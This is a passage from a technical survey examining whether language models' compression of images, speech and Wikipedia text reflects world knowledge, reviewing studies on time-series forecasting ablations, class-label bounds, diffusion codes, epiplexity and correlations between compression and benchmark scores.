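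A compressor that only copied would therefore compress steadily better as its context grew, even with no knowledge of the system behind the data. Other researchers had found this kind of power law when they applied text-trained models to physical systems, but it was unclear why training on text should help. Zhang and Gilpin propose that induction heads, which models develop to reuse phrases, also work on numbers. They trained the networks in their own experiments on time series, so their explanation remains a conjecture for text-trained models.

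Speech suits copying because the waveform of a voice keeps repeating. In LibriSpeech, a voice with a pitch of 100 hertz repeats about every 160 samples. FLAC predicts each sample from at most the previous 32, so it cannot use the previous cycle. A program that only found and copied that cycle could therefore save bits that FLAC does not. When Delétang and colleagues had Chinchilla continue a recording after 1,024 samples, the output fell into a repeating loop, which is consistent with copying. But language models also tend to loop when they generate text, so the loop is weak evidence by itself. A better test would be to make the copying program output probabilities, run it on the same chunks, and see how much of Chinchilla's lead over FLAC remains.

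### Removing the language model

Some forecasting systems contain a language model trained on text. A trained input layer converts the time series into vectors, the language model processes them, and a trained output layer converts the result into a forecast. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) simplified three such systems, built on GPT-2 or LLaMA, in three ways each. They removed the language model, replaced it with a single attention layer, or replaced it with a single transformer block. The replacements started with random parameters and were trained along with the rest of the system.

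They compared the versions on 13 datasets, including electricity use, traffic and weather, with two measures of error. For Time-LLM, a simplified version was best in all 26 comparisons. For the other two systems, CALF and OneFitsAll, a simplified version was best in 22 and 19. Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train on the weather data, while its simplified versions took about two minutes.

For CALF, they also tested what training on text contributes by comparing the pre-trained language model with a copy that had random parameters. They made this comparison both with and without training the language model further on the series.

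| Language model in CALF | Best result, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Random parameters, then trained on the series | 8 |
| Pre-trained on text, left unchanged | 5 |
| Pre-trained on text, then trained on the series | 3 |
| Random parameters, left unchanged | 0 |

The version with random, unchanged parameters never had the lowest error, but the gap was small. On hourly data from electricity transformers, its average error was 0.437, compared with 0.427 for the best version. The trained layers around the language model seem to account for almost all of the accuracy, so these datasets are a poor test of what a language model adds.

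Tan and colleagues also shuffled the order of the input values. If the language model contributed an understanding of sequences, shuffling should hurt the full systems more than the simplified ones. On the electricity transformer data, shuffling all the values raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and the simplified versions' error by 50% to 56%. But on weekly influenza data, Time-LLM's error rose by 99%, compared with 73% to 77% for the simplified versions. They see no meaningful difference overall, which fits most of their results but not the influenza result.

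A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls the evidence on language models in forecasting mixed. It also warns that removing the language model while also changing the input processing tests a different system, not the value of training on text. Tan and colleagues kept the other parts of each system, so their comparison largely avoids this problem. Their results are still only indirect evidence about compression. The systems they studied learn a special input layer, whereas Chinchilla received sound samples as ordinary characters and had to assign a probability to every value.

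Their random-parameter test would be useful for images. Tian and colleagues compressed images with an unchanged language model between trained input and output layers. If the same layers, trained the same way around a network with random parameters, gave almost the same compression rates, the training on text would have contributed almost nothing.

### What text teaches about the visible world

There is also good evidence that models trained on text learn something about how the world looks. Given a description, they can write programs that draw recognisable objects and scenes. They also learn to answer questions about photographs after relatively little training on images. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) investigates which kinds of text produce this ability.

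They trained language models from scratch and connected each one to a vision encoder, a separate network already trained to turn pictures into vectors. They then trained the combination on about a million captioned images and 3.5 million instruction examples, 2 million of which involved images, and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. Because the later stages were the same for every model, differences in the scores came from the text each language model was trained on.

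Han and colleagues trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law, literature or food. The models that did best on questions about space, depth and counting were trained either on text that involves a lot of reasoning (code, mathematics and academic writing) or on text rich in visual description (arts and food). The researchers then varied the share of each type in a mixed training set. Adding reasoning text kept improving the results until it made up about 75% of the total. A small amount of visual description was important, but the benefit of adding more soon levelled off.

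The best mixture in a finer search had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text, with an average score of 32.7%. The worst scored 30.7%. With reasoning text held at 60%, raising the visual share from 5% to 15% increased the score by 0.8 points, and raising it further to 30% lowered it by 1.1 points. The differences are small and each mixture was trained only once, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

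Some visual description was needed, which supports the view that facts from text can transfer. Code and mathematics had a larger effect, which suggests that much of the benefit is a general skill. Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and distinguish reasoning about images from perceiving them. The benefit of reasoning text appeared with three vision encoders, two of which had learned from pictures without captions. Perception depended much more on the encoder and on later training with images. No single type of text reliably improved perception, though broad web text worked best, especially for detecting small objects.

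Predicting the next pixel is much closer to perception than to reasoning. Chinchilla had no vision encoder to identify a group of characters as part of a dog. It may well have learned from text that dogs have fur and that fur has a fine, irregular texture, but to use this it would first have to recognise the dog from one small patch. The experiments by Han and colleagues show that text supplies knowledge a system can use once something else has identified the contents of a picture. They do not show whether this knowledge helps a system predict raw pixels.

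Scores on questions about pictures do not measure visual knowledge alone, because models can answer some of the questions from the wording, as Han and colleagues note. For example, a model asked the colour of a banana can answer correctly without the image. Compression tests avoid this problem because no question accompanies the pixels, but the model then also has no hint about which facts might be relevant.

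### Controls that would separate the explanations

Several experiments could directly distinguish the three explanations for compression. The table shows what should happen to a text-trained model's code length, or to its advantage over a comparable learner never trained on text, if one explanation accounts for the whole effect.

| Change | Facts about the world | General pattern learning | Number lists and encoded files |
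|---|---|---|---|
| Assign brightness levels to characters at random | much longer code | same code length, if the model only matches and counts | much longer code |
| Turn pictures into negatives, play sound backwards | longer code | almost no change | almost no change |
| Replace photographs with artificial textures that have the same local statistics | advantage disappears | advantage remains | advantage remains |
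| Remove number lists and encoded files from the training text | almost no change | almost no change | advantage shrinks |
| Remove descriptions of the visible world from the training text | advantage shrinks | almost no change | almost no change |

Neither Delétang and colleagues nor Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues ran these controls. Mirchandani and colleagues ran a version of the first, using random alphabets, but they measured the number of problems solved instead of code length.

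Random relabelling needs no new training, but its result could be hard to interpret. Suppose there are 128 brightness levels, and each pixel differs from the one before by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, all equally likely (with level 127 next to level 0). The entropy is 2.32 bits per pixel. One predictor counts how often each difference occurs. Another keeps separate counts of what follows each brightness level. Both begin with a count of 1/128 for every possibility. After 1,920 pixels, if every outcome has occurred exactly as often as expected, the first has used an average of 2.35 bits per pixel and the second 4.68. The second does much worse because each level has occurred only 15 times, and its counts for level 60 don't inform its predictions after level 61.

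Relabelling the levels at random would ruin the first predictor but leave the second at 4.68 bits, although neither contains any facts about photographs. If Chinchilla's code length stayed the same after relabelling, that would be strong evidence that the model was matching and counting. If the code length rose, the model must have been using the order of the levels, but it could have learned that neighbouring levels go together from number lists, the alphabetical order of characters, or the first few rows of the picture.

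The number-list explanation also fits the earlier finding that untuned Llama 3 compressed photographs better as decimal numbers than as ASCII characters. The finding is only weak evidence for it, because the dropped bit may account for part of the gap, and the gap was only 1.3 points on one of the three sets of photographs.

Negatives and reversed sound avoid the problem with order. In a negative, level 0 becomes 127, level 1 becomes 126, and so on, so close values remain close. The change is reversible, so the entropy stays the same. But expectations about the world no longer fit, because skies are now dark and shadows bright. Reversed speech keeps its pitch and repetitions, but sounds that normally start abruptly and fade now swell and stop abruptly. If these changes increase the code length more for a language model than for a learner not trained on text, the difference would count as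 evidence that the language model has knowledge about real pictures and voices.

Completely shuffling the pixels in each patch is less useful for this purpose because it destroys local patterns as well as objects, so all three explanations predict a large increase. The saving that remains comes from counting how often each value occurs, and it still shows how much of the compression needs no information about position.

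Artificial textures test for objects more directly. A program can generate patches with the same range of brightness and the same similarity between neighbouring pixels as photographs, but without any dogs or houses. The difficulty is that such textures may have a higher entropy than photographs. Real edges are long and continuous, for example, which any good pattern learner could exploit. A longer code for the textures would therefore not show that the model had used facts from text. The experiment needs a second learner with no text training, such as that of Cowsik and colleagues, and the quantity to measure is

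[L₀(photographs) − L₁(photographs)] − [L₀(textures) − L₁(textures)]

where L₁ is the code length of the text-trained model and L₀ that of the other learner. If text supplies knowledge about the contents of pictures, the result should be clearly positive. If it supplies only a better general skill, the two advantages should be about equal.

The last two controls require training new models, but Han and colleagues have shown that this is feasible. Researchers could test their 16 existing models, each trained on one source of text, on compressing grayscale patches without a vision encoder, and check whether the models trained on code, on visual description or on ordinary literature do best. Their models of five sizes, all trained on web text, could also show how transfer depends on the number of parameters.

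Shuffling the values within each column of the number lists would be more precise than deleting the lists, which would also make the training text less varied and might weaken general pattern learning. The model would still train on the same digits in the same formats, but it would no longer learn from them that successive measurements tend to be close together. If its compression of photographs and speech then got worse while its compression of ordinary text stayed the same, the number lists would be responsible for the part of the saving that was lost.

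## What the saved bits are about

Experiments like these can detect knowledge about the world only if it changes the code length noticeably. Some knowledge about a picture, such as what it shows, may save very few bits. A patch of 32 by 64 grayscale pixels takes 16,384 bits uncompressed, and most of a compressor's output encodes small differences in brightness.

### The value of a class label

The best-known competition based on ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog and types of boat. Suppose a compressor receives the correct class of each patch for free. Let p(x | c) be the probability that a good predictor gives to patch x when it knows the class c. Averaging over all the classes gives a predictor that never receives a label:

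q(x) = (1/1000) Σ p(x | c)

This is a Bayesian mixture of 1,000 equally weighted sources. Because the sum includes p(x | c)/1000 for the correct class, doing without the label adds at most log₂ 1000, or 9.97 bits. The label therefore saves at most about 10 bits per patch on average, which is 0.06% of the raw size and less than half a percent of Chinchilla 70B's lead over PNG, about 2,245 bits per patch. Delétang and colleagues report their rates to a tenth of a percentage point, or 16 bits per patch, which is more than the label can save.

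A longer description also can't save more bits, on average, than it takes to send. At Shannon's estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, a 100-word caption takes roughly 360 to 780 bits, or 2% to 5% of the raw patch.

Understanding involves far more than knowing a label. Someone who understands dogs also knows how fur lies, how light falls on a rounded body and how a background blurs. The derivation assumes all of this knowledge, because it starts from a predictor p(x | c) that already encodes what each class looks like.

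Suppose, for example, that half of all patches are completely black and the other half completely white. A predictor that models these two kinds of patch needs 1 bit for the first pixel and none for the rest. One that gives black and white equal chances at every pixel needs 1 bit per pixel, or 2,048 bits in total. Modeling how the classes look therefore saves 2,047 bits, although the label carries only 1 bit of information.

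However, a predictor can get most of that saving without any information about the classes. The counting rule for coins, which adds ½ to each count, starts with no information about the patches and needs only about 6 bits for either kind. The 10-bit bound therefore limits how many bits an object's name can save, but not how many can be saved by knowledge of its appearance. How much that knowledge saves depends on how quickly a predictor without it could learn the same regularities from the first few rows.

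### Good compression with bad samples

A second bound concerns the images a model generates when it draws each pixel from its own probabilities. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, consider a mixture of a good model p and a bad model q, which treats every image as random noise:

m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Because q(x) cannot be negative, m(x) is at least p(x)/100. The mixture's code is therefore longer than p's by at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. On a 2,048-pixel patch, this is 0.04% of the raw size, so a rate of 48.0% would rise to at most 48.04%. Yet 99 out of 100 images generated by the mixture would be noise.

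The same trick can make a model's samples look better. If q picks a stored training photograph at random and adds noise too faint to notice, the mixture generates convincing photographs at least 99% of the time, and its code is again at most 6.6 bits longer than that of p. The stored photographs alone would compress new pictures very badly. Theis and colleagues conclude that code length and the appearance of samples are largely independent.

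The bound doesn't show that the mixture lacks knowledge, because the mixture relies almost entirely on p after a few pixels of real data. If p needs 3.84 bits per pixel and the noise model needs 8, each pixel of a real photograph multiplies the odds in favour of p by about 18. The odds start at 1 to 99, favour p after two pixels, and reach about 18,000 to 1 after five. Theis and colleagues point out that such a mixture would fill in missing pixels or classify images almost as well as p alone. Poor samples are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, and good samples don't reliably follow from a low code length.

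### Bits for imperceptible detail

Researchers have measured what the bits encode in one kind of image generator, the diffusion model. During training, an algorithm adds noise to photographs in many small steps, and a network learns to reverse each step. The network can then produce a new picture from pure noise. It can also be used to compress a picture, in which case the sender first describes a very noisy version and then progressively cleaner ones.

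*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) measured this code on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 32 by 32 pixels with three 8-bit colour values each. The model needed 3.75 bits per colour value, or 47% of the original 8. The first 1.78 bits were enough to reconstruct the picture with a typical error of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 255. The other 1.97 bits, more than half of the code, corrected errors too small to see.

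They also trained the network in two ways. Training it to minimise the code length gave 3.70 bits per value. A simplified objective, which gave less weight to removing the faintest noise and so to fine detail, gave a slightly worse 3.75 but much better pictures. Its pictures scored 3.17, compared with 13.51 for the first objective, on a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images (lower is better).

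The share of bits that describe imperceptible detail applies to this model's code and may differ for others. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that other types of network already compressed CIFAR-10 better. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports a best rate of 2.37 bits per value, or 30% of the uncompressed size, so more than a third of the 3.75 bits were avoidable. Some of the supposedly random detail may have been predictable, although the totals do not show which part of the code shrank.

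### Short codes for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether a model gives its shortest codes to the kind of data it was trained on. They trained Glow, a type of network that computes the exact probability density of an image, on one collection of images and measured the code length on others. The table gives their results as raw rates in percent.

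| Training images | Test images | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Clothing | 37.0 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 22.9 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 29.9 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 25.7 |

The network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles needed about 3,300 fewer bits for a picture of a house number than for a new photograph of an animal or vehicle. Two other types of network also gave shorter codes to the unfamiliar images. But a network trained on house numbers did not give shorter codes to CIFAR-10 photographs. For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the difference by the averages and variances of the pixel values and the shape of the model's probability function, without reference to what the images showed.

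*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) traced the effect to the simplicity of the images. One of its experiments, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), started with random noise and averaged neighbouring pixels over larger and larger areas. As the images became smoother, networks gave them higher probabilities, although their content was no more like that of the training photographs.

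To correct for simplicity, they subtracted the size of the same image under an ordinary compressor:

score = code length under the model − compressed size under the ordinary compressor

A high score suggests that the image is unlike the training data, because the model compresses it poorly compared with a program that has no training. The corrected score detected unfamiliar images about as well as existing methods or better. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that diffusion models need a similar correction. In these models, the simplicity of an image mostly affects the part of the code for the faintest noise, where Ho and colleagues found the imperceptible detail.

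A year after their first paper, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) gave another explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. For example, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable result of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. An ideal code needs 152 bits for that result and about 469 for an ordinary one with around 900 heads. But a run of 1,000 heads would be very strange. A test for unfamiliar data should therefore check whether their code length is close to the usual one, since a much shorter code is also suspicious. This test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases from the earlier paper.

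These findings make it risky to compare rates across kinds of data. Chinchilla 70B compresses speech to a lower rate than images, but much of that gap comes from the data, since FLAC on speech and PNG on images show a similar difference. The gap therefore does not mean that the model knows more about voices than about photographs. This is another reason to compare a text-trained model with a learner that has no text training.

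### Chinchilla's continuations of photographs

Delétang and colleagues also used Chinchilla 70B and gzip to complete photographs of 500 by 290 pixels. They gave each program the left half of every row and had it generate the right half one pixel at a time. Both produced incoherent pictures. Chinchilla's were much less noisy than gzip's and began with plausible continuations, but they got worse towards the right edge as errors accumulated.

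This is weak evidence that Chinchilla had learned little about the contents of photographs despite its good compression rate. The model generated each row without access to the rows above, so it could not have lined up the edge of a roof or a face from one row to the next. Even a model with perfect knowledge of photographs would have produced a ragged picture this way. In the compression test, Chinchilla could use all the earlier rows of a patch.

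Generating pixels is also harder than compressing them in that a generator has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. A compressor predicts each pixel from the true earlier ones, so a bad prediction uses extra bits but does not change the input for later predictions. Still, the continuations show, as the mixture bound would suggest, that a rate of 48.0% does not guarantee coherent pictures. Having Chinchilla generate the lower half of a patch from the top half, with all the earlier rows in its context, could show more about what it has learned.

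### World knowledge in Wikipedia

With text, world knowledge seems more likely to save many bits. A model that knows the capital of France can predict "Paris" better than any model that knows only letter frequencies. *Micro-Diffusion Compression* (Tacconelli, 2026) quantifies this for enwik8, the first 100 megabytes of the Hutter Prize file.

Tacconelli's compressor, Midicoth, starts with no training and predicts each byte from counts of what has followed similar contexts. It compresses the file to 1.753 bits per byte. Nacrith, which uses a language model already trained on other text, compresses it to 0.939. The difference is 0.814 bits per byte, or 46% of Midicoth's total. Tacconelli concludes that world knowledge, rather than local byte statistics, accounts for about 46% of the "remaining compressible information" in the file.

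Tacconelli's own tables contain evidence against this conclusion. They include results for PAQ8px and CMIX, which use context mixing. These compressors combine the predictions of hundreds or thousands of small models and adjust how much weight each one gets as they read the file. The table gives bits per byte for enwik8 and for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, a file of only 152 kilobytes.

| Program | Starts with a trained language model | enwik8 | Alice |
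|---|---|---|---|
| xz | no | 1.989 | 2.551 |
| Midicoth | no | 1.753 | 2.119 |
| PAQ8px | no | 1.27 | 1.728 |
| CMIX | no | 1.17 | 1.635 |
| ts_zip | yes | 1.11 | 1.142 |
| Nacrith | yes | 0.939 | 0.918 |

On enwik8, PAQ8px closes 59% of the gap between Midicoth and Nacrith, and CMIX closes 72%. If Tacconelli had used CMIX instead of Midicoth, the same calculation would have given 20% rather than 46%. Also replacing Nacrith with ts_zip would have given only 5%. The 46% therefore depends heavily on using Midicoth as the untrained program, which Tacconelli designed to be simple and fast.

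Even the 20% covers more than world knowledge. A trained language model also starts with English spelling, grammar and vocabulary, and it may have memorised some of the articles if its training text included Wikipedia. An untrained program, meanwhile, can learn facts from the file. If one article gives a composer's birthplace, the program may use that when another article mentions the composer. The gap between CMIX and Nacrith therefore measures the advantage of earlier training, which leaves out world knowledge that an untrained program can learn from the file.

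The figures for *Alice* support this reading. CMIX does much worse on the short book than on Wikipedia, whereas ts_zip does about equally well on both. Nacrith's advantage over CMIX is 44% on *Alice* and 20% on enwik8, probably because CMIX can't learn English from 152 kilobytes but can learn much of what the language models had already learned from 100 megabytes of text. Memorisation may again inflate the difference, since the web contains many copies of *Alice*.

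The phrase "remaining compressible information" is also misleading. Midicoth's 1.753 bits per byte include information that no program could remove, and nobody knows how much. If the true entropy were 0.8 bits per byte, only 0.953 of those bits would be compressible, and Nacrith would have removed 85% of that. Isolating the value of facts would require measuring code length on the words that state them, in text written after the model's training.

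### Structure functions

Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a general way to separate the regularities in data from noise in 1974. Instead of looking only for the shortest total description, his structure function gives the shortest code for the data x at each limit on the complexity of the model:

h(α) = min { −log₂ P(x) : K(P) ≤ α }

Here P is a model that assigns probabilities to data, K(P) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and α is the limit in bits. As α grows, better models become available and h(α) falls.

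Grünwald's sequence of 10,000 bits, of which 2,000 are 1s, shows what the curve looks like. If the model gets almost no bits, the best choice is a fair coin, and the data take 10,000 bits to encode. Stating the number of 1s takes about 13 more bits and lowers the code length to about 7,219 bits. After that, the model can only store parts of the sequence, and each further bit of model saves at most one bit of code. The structure is what the model contains at the bend in the curve, about 13 bits here, and the remaining 7,219 or so bits are noise.

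Like K, the structure function is not computable. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict what language models should learn first. A small model should store regularities that occur in every sentence, such as grammar, because they save the most bits. A larger model also has room for common facts, and a still larger one for rare facts.

They turned this into a mathematical model of text in which each sentence combines a fact with a way of expressing it. The number of grammatical rules is fixed, but new facts keep appearing as the amount of text grows. A few facts occur very often and most occur rarely. For N sentences, they prove that the ideal learner's average excess code length per sentence is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

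A/N^(1−α) + B/N

In this formula, α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how many rare facts there are, and A and B depend on the complexity of the facts and the grammar. The first term is for facts and the second is for grammar. If α is 0.5, 100 times as much text reduces the grammar term by a factor of 100 but the fact term by a factor of only 10. Most of the later improvement therefore comes from facts.

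Pan and colleagues tested the theory by training networks on artificial data about individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others. At first, the loss fell at about the same rate for all individuals, which they attribute to the networks learning the sentence patterns. The networks then learned facts about frequent individuals before rare ones. Smaller networks never learned facts below a certain frequency, even after sufficient training, and gave wrong answers. When all individuals appeared equally often, the loss stayed nearly flat until the network reached a critical size and then dropped sharply.

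These results help explain why average code length is a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact. A fact that occurs in one sentence in a million contributes almost nothing to the average, however important it is. But the experiments cannot show how real text divides into grammar and facts, because Pan and colleagues built that division into their data. In their theory, they also assume that facts are independent of each other, whereas a world model would be useful because facts depend on each other, which lets a few rules replace a long list of facts.

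### Epiplexity

The structure function also ignores the time a program needs. Without the password, for example, no practical compressor can find the short description of Mahoney's encrypted zeros. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, include this limitation in the definition. For data X, they consider every program P that assigns probabilities within a time limit T and choose the one with the shortest expected total:

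P* = the program that minimises [ length of P + average of −log₂ P(X) ]

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the average code length under P* is the time-bounded entropy. These are the two parts, measured separately, of the best two-part code that a time-limited computer can use. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, the output of a secure random number generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produces it.

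Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. Their simpler method, which Blier and Ollivier suggested, subtracts the code length under the finished network from the prequential code length. The result is not a strict bound, because it is the difference between two upper bounds.

The more rigorous method describes the network by a training run that the receiver can repeat. A "student" network trains on data sampled from a "teacher" network, and the sender transmits only enough bits to pick out those samples. The number of bits sent at each step is roughly the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. Any typical sample from the teacher works, so the sender doesn't have to encode the noise in a particular dataset. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long, and its estimates are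 usually several times smaller, but both methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

Finzi and colleagues first applied the measure to cellular automata with a single row of cells. Each network received a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the network soon predicted perfectly, and both the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity were low. With rule 30, the network learned nothing, so the time-bounded entropy was high and the epiplexity was close to zero. With rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways, the network kept improving for a long time, and the epiplexity was much higher than for the other two rules.

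An experiment with chess shows that a longer code can accompany more useful learning. Finzi and colleagues wrote each game either as the moves followed by the final position, or in the reverse order. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, but inferring the moves from the position is hard. With enough computation, the second order gave a longer code and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, networks first trained on the second order were as good at chess puzzles as those first trained on the other, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

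Among ordinary datasets, compared with equal numbers of tokens and the same limit on computation, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games. CIFAR-5M, a large collection of small images similar to CIFAR-10, had the most total information but the lowest epiplexity. More than 99% of that information, mostly the exact values of pixels, was unpredictable to the networks. In estimates for a trillion tokens, based on published loss curves, text again had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Converting images into a smaller set of learned visual tokens greatly increased their epiplexity, probably because the networks could then mainly model larger features.

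Ho and colleagues likewise found that most of the code for an image describes fine detail. However, the 99% depends on the amount of data, as an adjusted compression rate does. When computation is not a limit, epiplexity estimated from loss curves grows more slowly than the dataset. If ten times as much data raised epiplexity fivefold, for example, its share of the total would fall by about half. A small share therefore does not mean that a network has learned little.

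High epiplexity doesn't mean that a network has found the true rules either. In another experiment with rule 54, one type of network had to predict the final row directly, while another could work through the intermediate rows. As computation increased, the first type gained epiplexity, probably by learning more about the shapes and their collisions. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the second type compressed better and its epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because it had learned the short rule that generates the rows. The network with the more accurate model of the process thus contained less structure by this measure.

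Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its content, so it cannot show whether a network has learned about objects or only about textures. They also measured networks trained from scratch on each kind of data, whereas Chinchilla was trained on text before being applied to images. Giving the program access to an existing model would extend their definition to this case. One could then compare the epiplexity of photographs with and without access to a text-trained model. A large drop would mean that the model already contained much of the structure that a network would otherwise have to learn from photographs.

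## Whether better compression goes with greater ability

Average code length is a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact, but it might still track general ability across many models. If the models that compress text best were also the best at answering questions, writing programs and solving mathematics problems, that would support the Hutter Prize organisers' view that compression is a measure of intelligence. Several groups have tested this on open-weight models.

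### Scores and code lengths across 31 models

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares how well 31 language models compress text with their scores on 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The models had between 1.3 and 72 billion parameters, and all were base models, which have had their main training on text but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. For each of three abilities, the researchers collected about 100 million characters of related text.

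| Ability | Text compressed | Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | web pages | trivia, exam questions, everyday situations | −0.935 |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | writing short programs | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | research papers | school and competition problems | −0.953 |

A correlation of −1 would put every model on a straight line, with higher scores for fewer bits per character. When scores were averaged across all three areas, the correlation was −0.93, and scores typically differed from the fitted line by 3.1 percentage points. Most individual benchmarks also had correlations close to −0.9 or stronger.

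Small differences in compression went with large differences in benchmark scores. Falcon 7B needed 0.649 bits per character to compress web pages and averaged 47.9% on the knowledge benchmarks, while Llama 2 70B needed 0.527 bits and averaged 63.1%. If each character originally takes one byte, the compressed text is 8.1% of its original size for Falcon 7B and 6.6% for Llama 2 70B.

Compression tracks an ability more closely when the compressed text matches that ability. Huang and colleagues found a considerably weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For mathematics problems that the models solved by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers correlated more strongly with scores than compression of either alone. This suggests that compression measures skill with particular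 kinds of text more than it measures one general ability.

### Memorised text

A model can get a good score or a short code because it trained on the test data. To guard against this, Huang and colleagues used the newest text they could find, from June to October 2023. However, some of the models came out in 2024, so their training data could have included part of that text.

The researchers also checked whether the models had trained on the benchmark questions. They looked at the 20% of tokens in each question that a model rated least probable. If even these tokens were fairly probable, the model had probably trained on the question. Three Qwen models from Alibaba gave suspiciously high probabilities to two mathematics benchmarks, so the researchers left these models out of the mathematics correlation. Qwen 72B compressed mathematics papers almost exactly as well as Llemma 34B, but averaged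 58.1% on the benchmarks, while Llemma averaged 42.3%.

Memorisation can have an even larger effect on compression. In *Llamazip*, Dréano, Molloy and Murphy (2025) built a compressor that stores only the tokens Llama 3 8B fails to predict. It reduced *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 2.5% of its original size and *Frankenstein* to 3.7%, but it reduced three texts published after the model's release only to between 25% and 27%. Brotli, an ordinary compressor, reduced all five to between 28% and 32%, so the two classics are not especially easy to compress.

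Memorisation may also grow with model size. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024; not the LMCompress team) tested 14 models on text from 2017 to 2023. They compressed monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles, BBC news, code and scientific papers, and treated 2023 as the period after training. The table gives compression rates in percent, with the 2017–2022 rates calculated from their results.

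| Compressor | Wikipedia, 2017–2022 | Wikipedia, 2023 | News, 2017–2022 | News, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 7.42 | 7.75 | 8.13 | 8.53 |
| LLaMA 13B | 6.41 | 6.98 | 7.90 | 8.36 |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.57 | 4.67 | 7.24 | 7.99 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.37 | 4.00 | 6.66 | 7.37 |
| gzip | 37.8 | 37.7 | 36.5 | 37.3 |

On Wikipedia, the compressed size rose by 4% for LLaMA 7B, 9% for LLaMA 13B and 31% for LLaMA 65B. (The paper's text gives 20% for the 65B model, which does not match its table.) With gzip, the size hardly changed. Larger models may have memorised more of the articles, or they may have learned more facts that later went out of date. Even the 2023 rates are probably lower than they would be on unseen text, because much of each article was already in its earlier versions.

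If larger models remember more of the test text and also score higher on benchmarks, memorisation will strengthen the correlation between compression and benchmark scores. Fresh text reduces this problem, but a fresh collection of web pages may include machine-written text, which could favour models that write in a similar style. Dréano and colleagues found that text written by language models compressed to about 15% of its original size, compared with at least 25% for the new human texts. Brotli also compressed the machine-written text better, but by a smaller margin.

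### Tokenizers and context length

Models divide text into tokens differently, so their log losses per token are not comparable. Counting bits per character or per byte removes this problem. On the 2023 Wikipedia text, Qwen 7B averaged 2.75 bits per token and Llama 2 7B averaged 2.31. Qwen has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2, and it divided the text into fewer, longer tokens. Per byte, the two were much closer, at 0.622 and 0.603 bits.

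Compression also depends on how much text precedes each token. When Li, Guo and colleagues cut the text into separate chunks of about 2,000 tokens, Mistral 7B reached a compression rate of 7.64%, slightly worse than Llama 2 7B's 7.54%. Chunks four times as long lowered Mistral's rate to 7.46%. Overlapping the shorter chunks, so that every token after the first chunk had at least 1,500 tokens before it, lowered it to 7.39%. Giving only Mistral overlapping chunks would therefore reverse the order of the two models. Huang and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same context of 1,900 tokens, also with overlaps. Because that context is short, their results don't cover tasks that depend on long documents.

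### Other languages, altered text, images and sound

A model that compresses ordinary English well may do badly on other text. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on eight languages and on two altered versions of enwik8, the 100-megabyte Wikipedia file. One version had words swapped around, and the other had each letter of the alphabet replaced with a different one. The table gives compression rates in percent.

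| Text | Llama 3.2 1B | LZMA |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 28.0 | 24.8 |
| enwik8, words swapped | 35.2 | 28.4 |
| enwik8, letters replaced | 63.4 | 24.8 |
| Hindi stories | 32.2 | 8.8 |

Replacing the letters removes no regularity from the file. Anyone with the key of a few dozen letters can restore the original, and LZMA compresses both versions equally well. The language model's compressed file more than doubled in size because most of what the model had learned about English applied only to the usual spelling. This resembles the proposed test of assigning brightness levels to characters at random. The text model could not compensate for the relabelling by learning the new spelling from its context.

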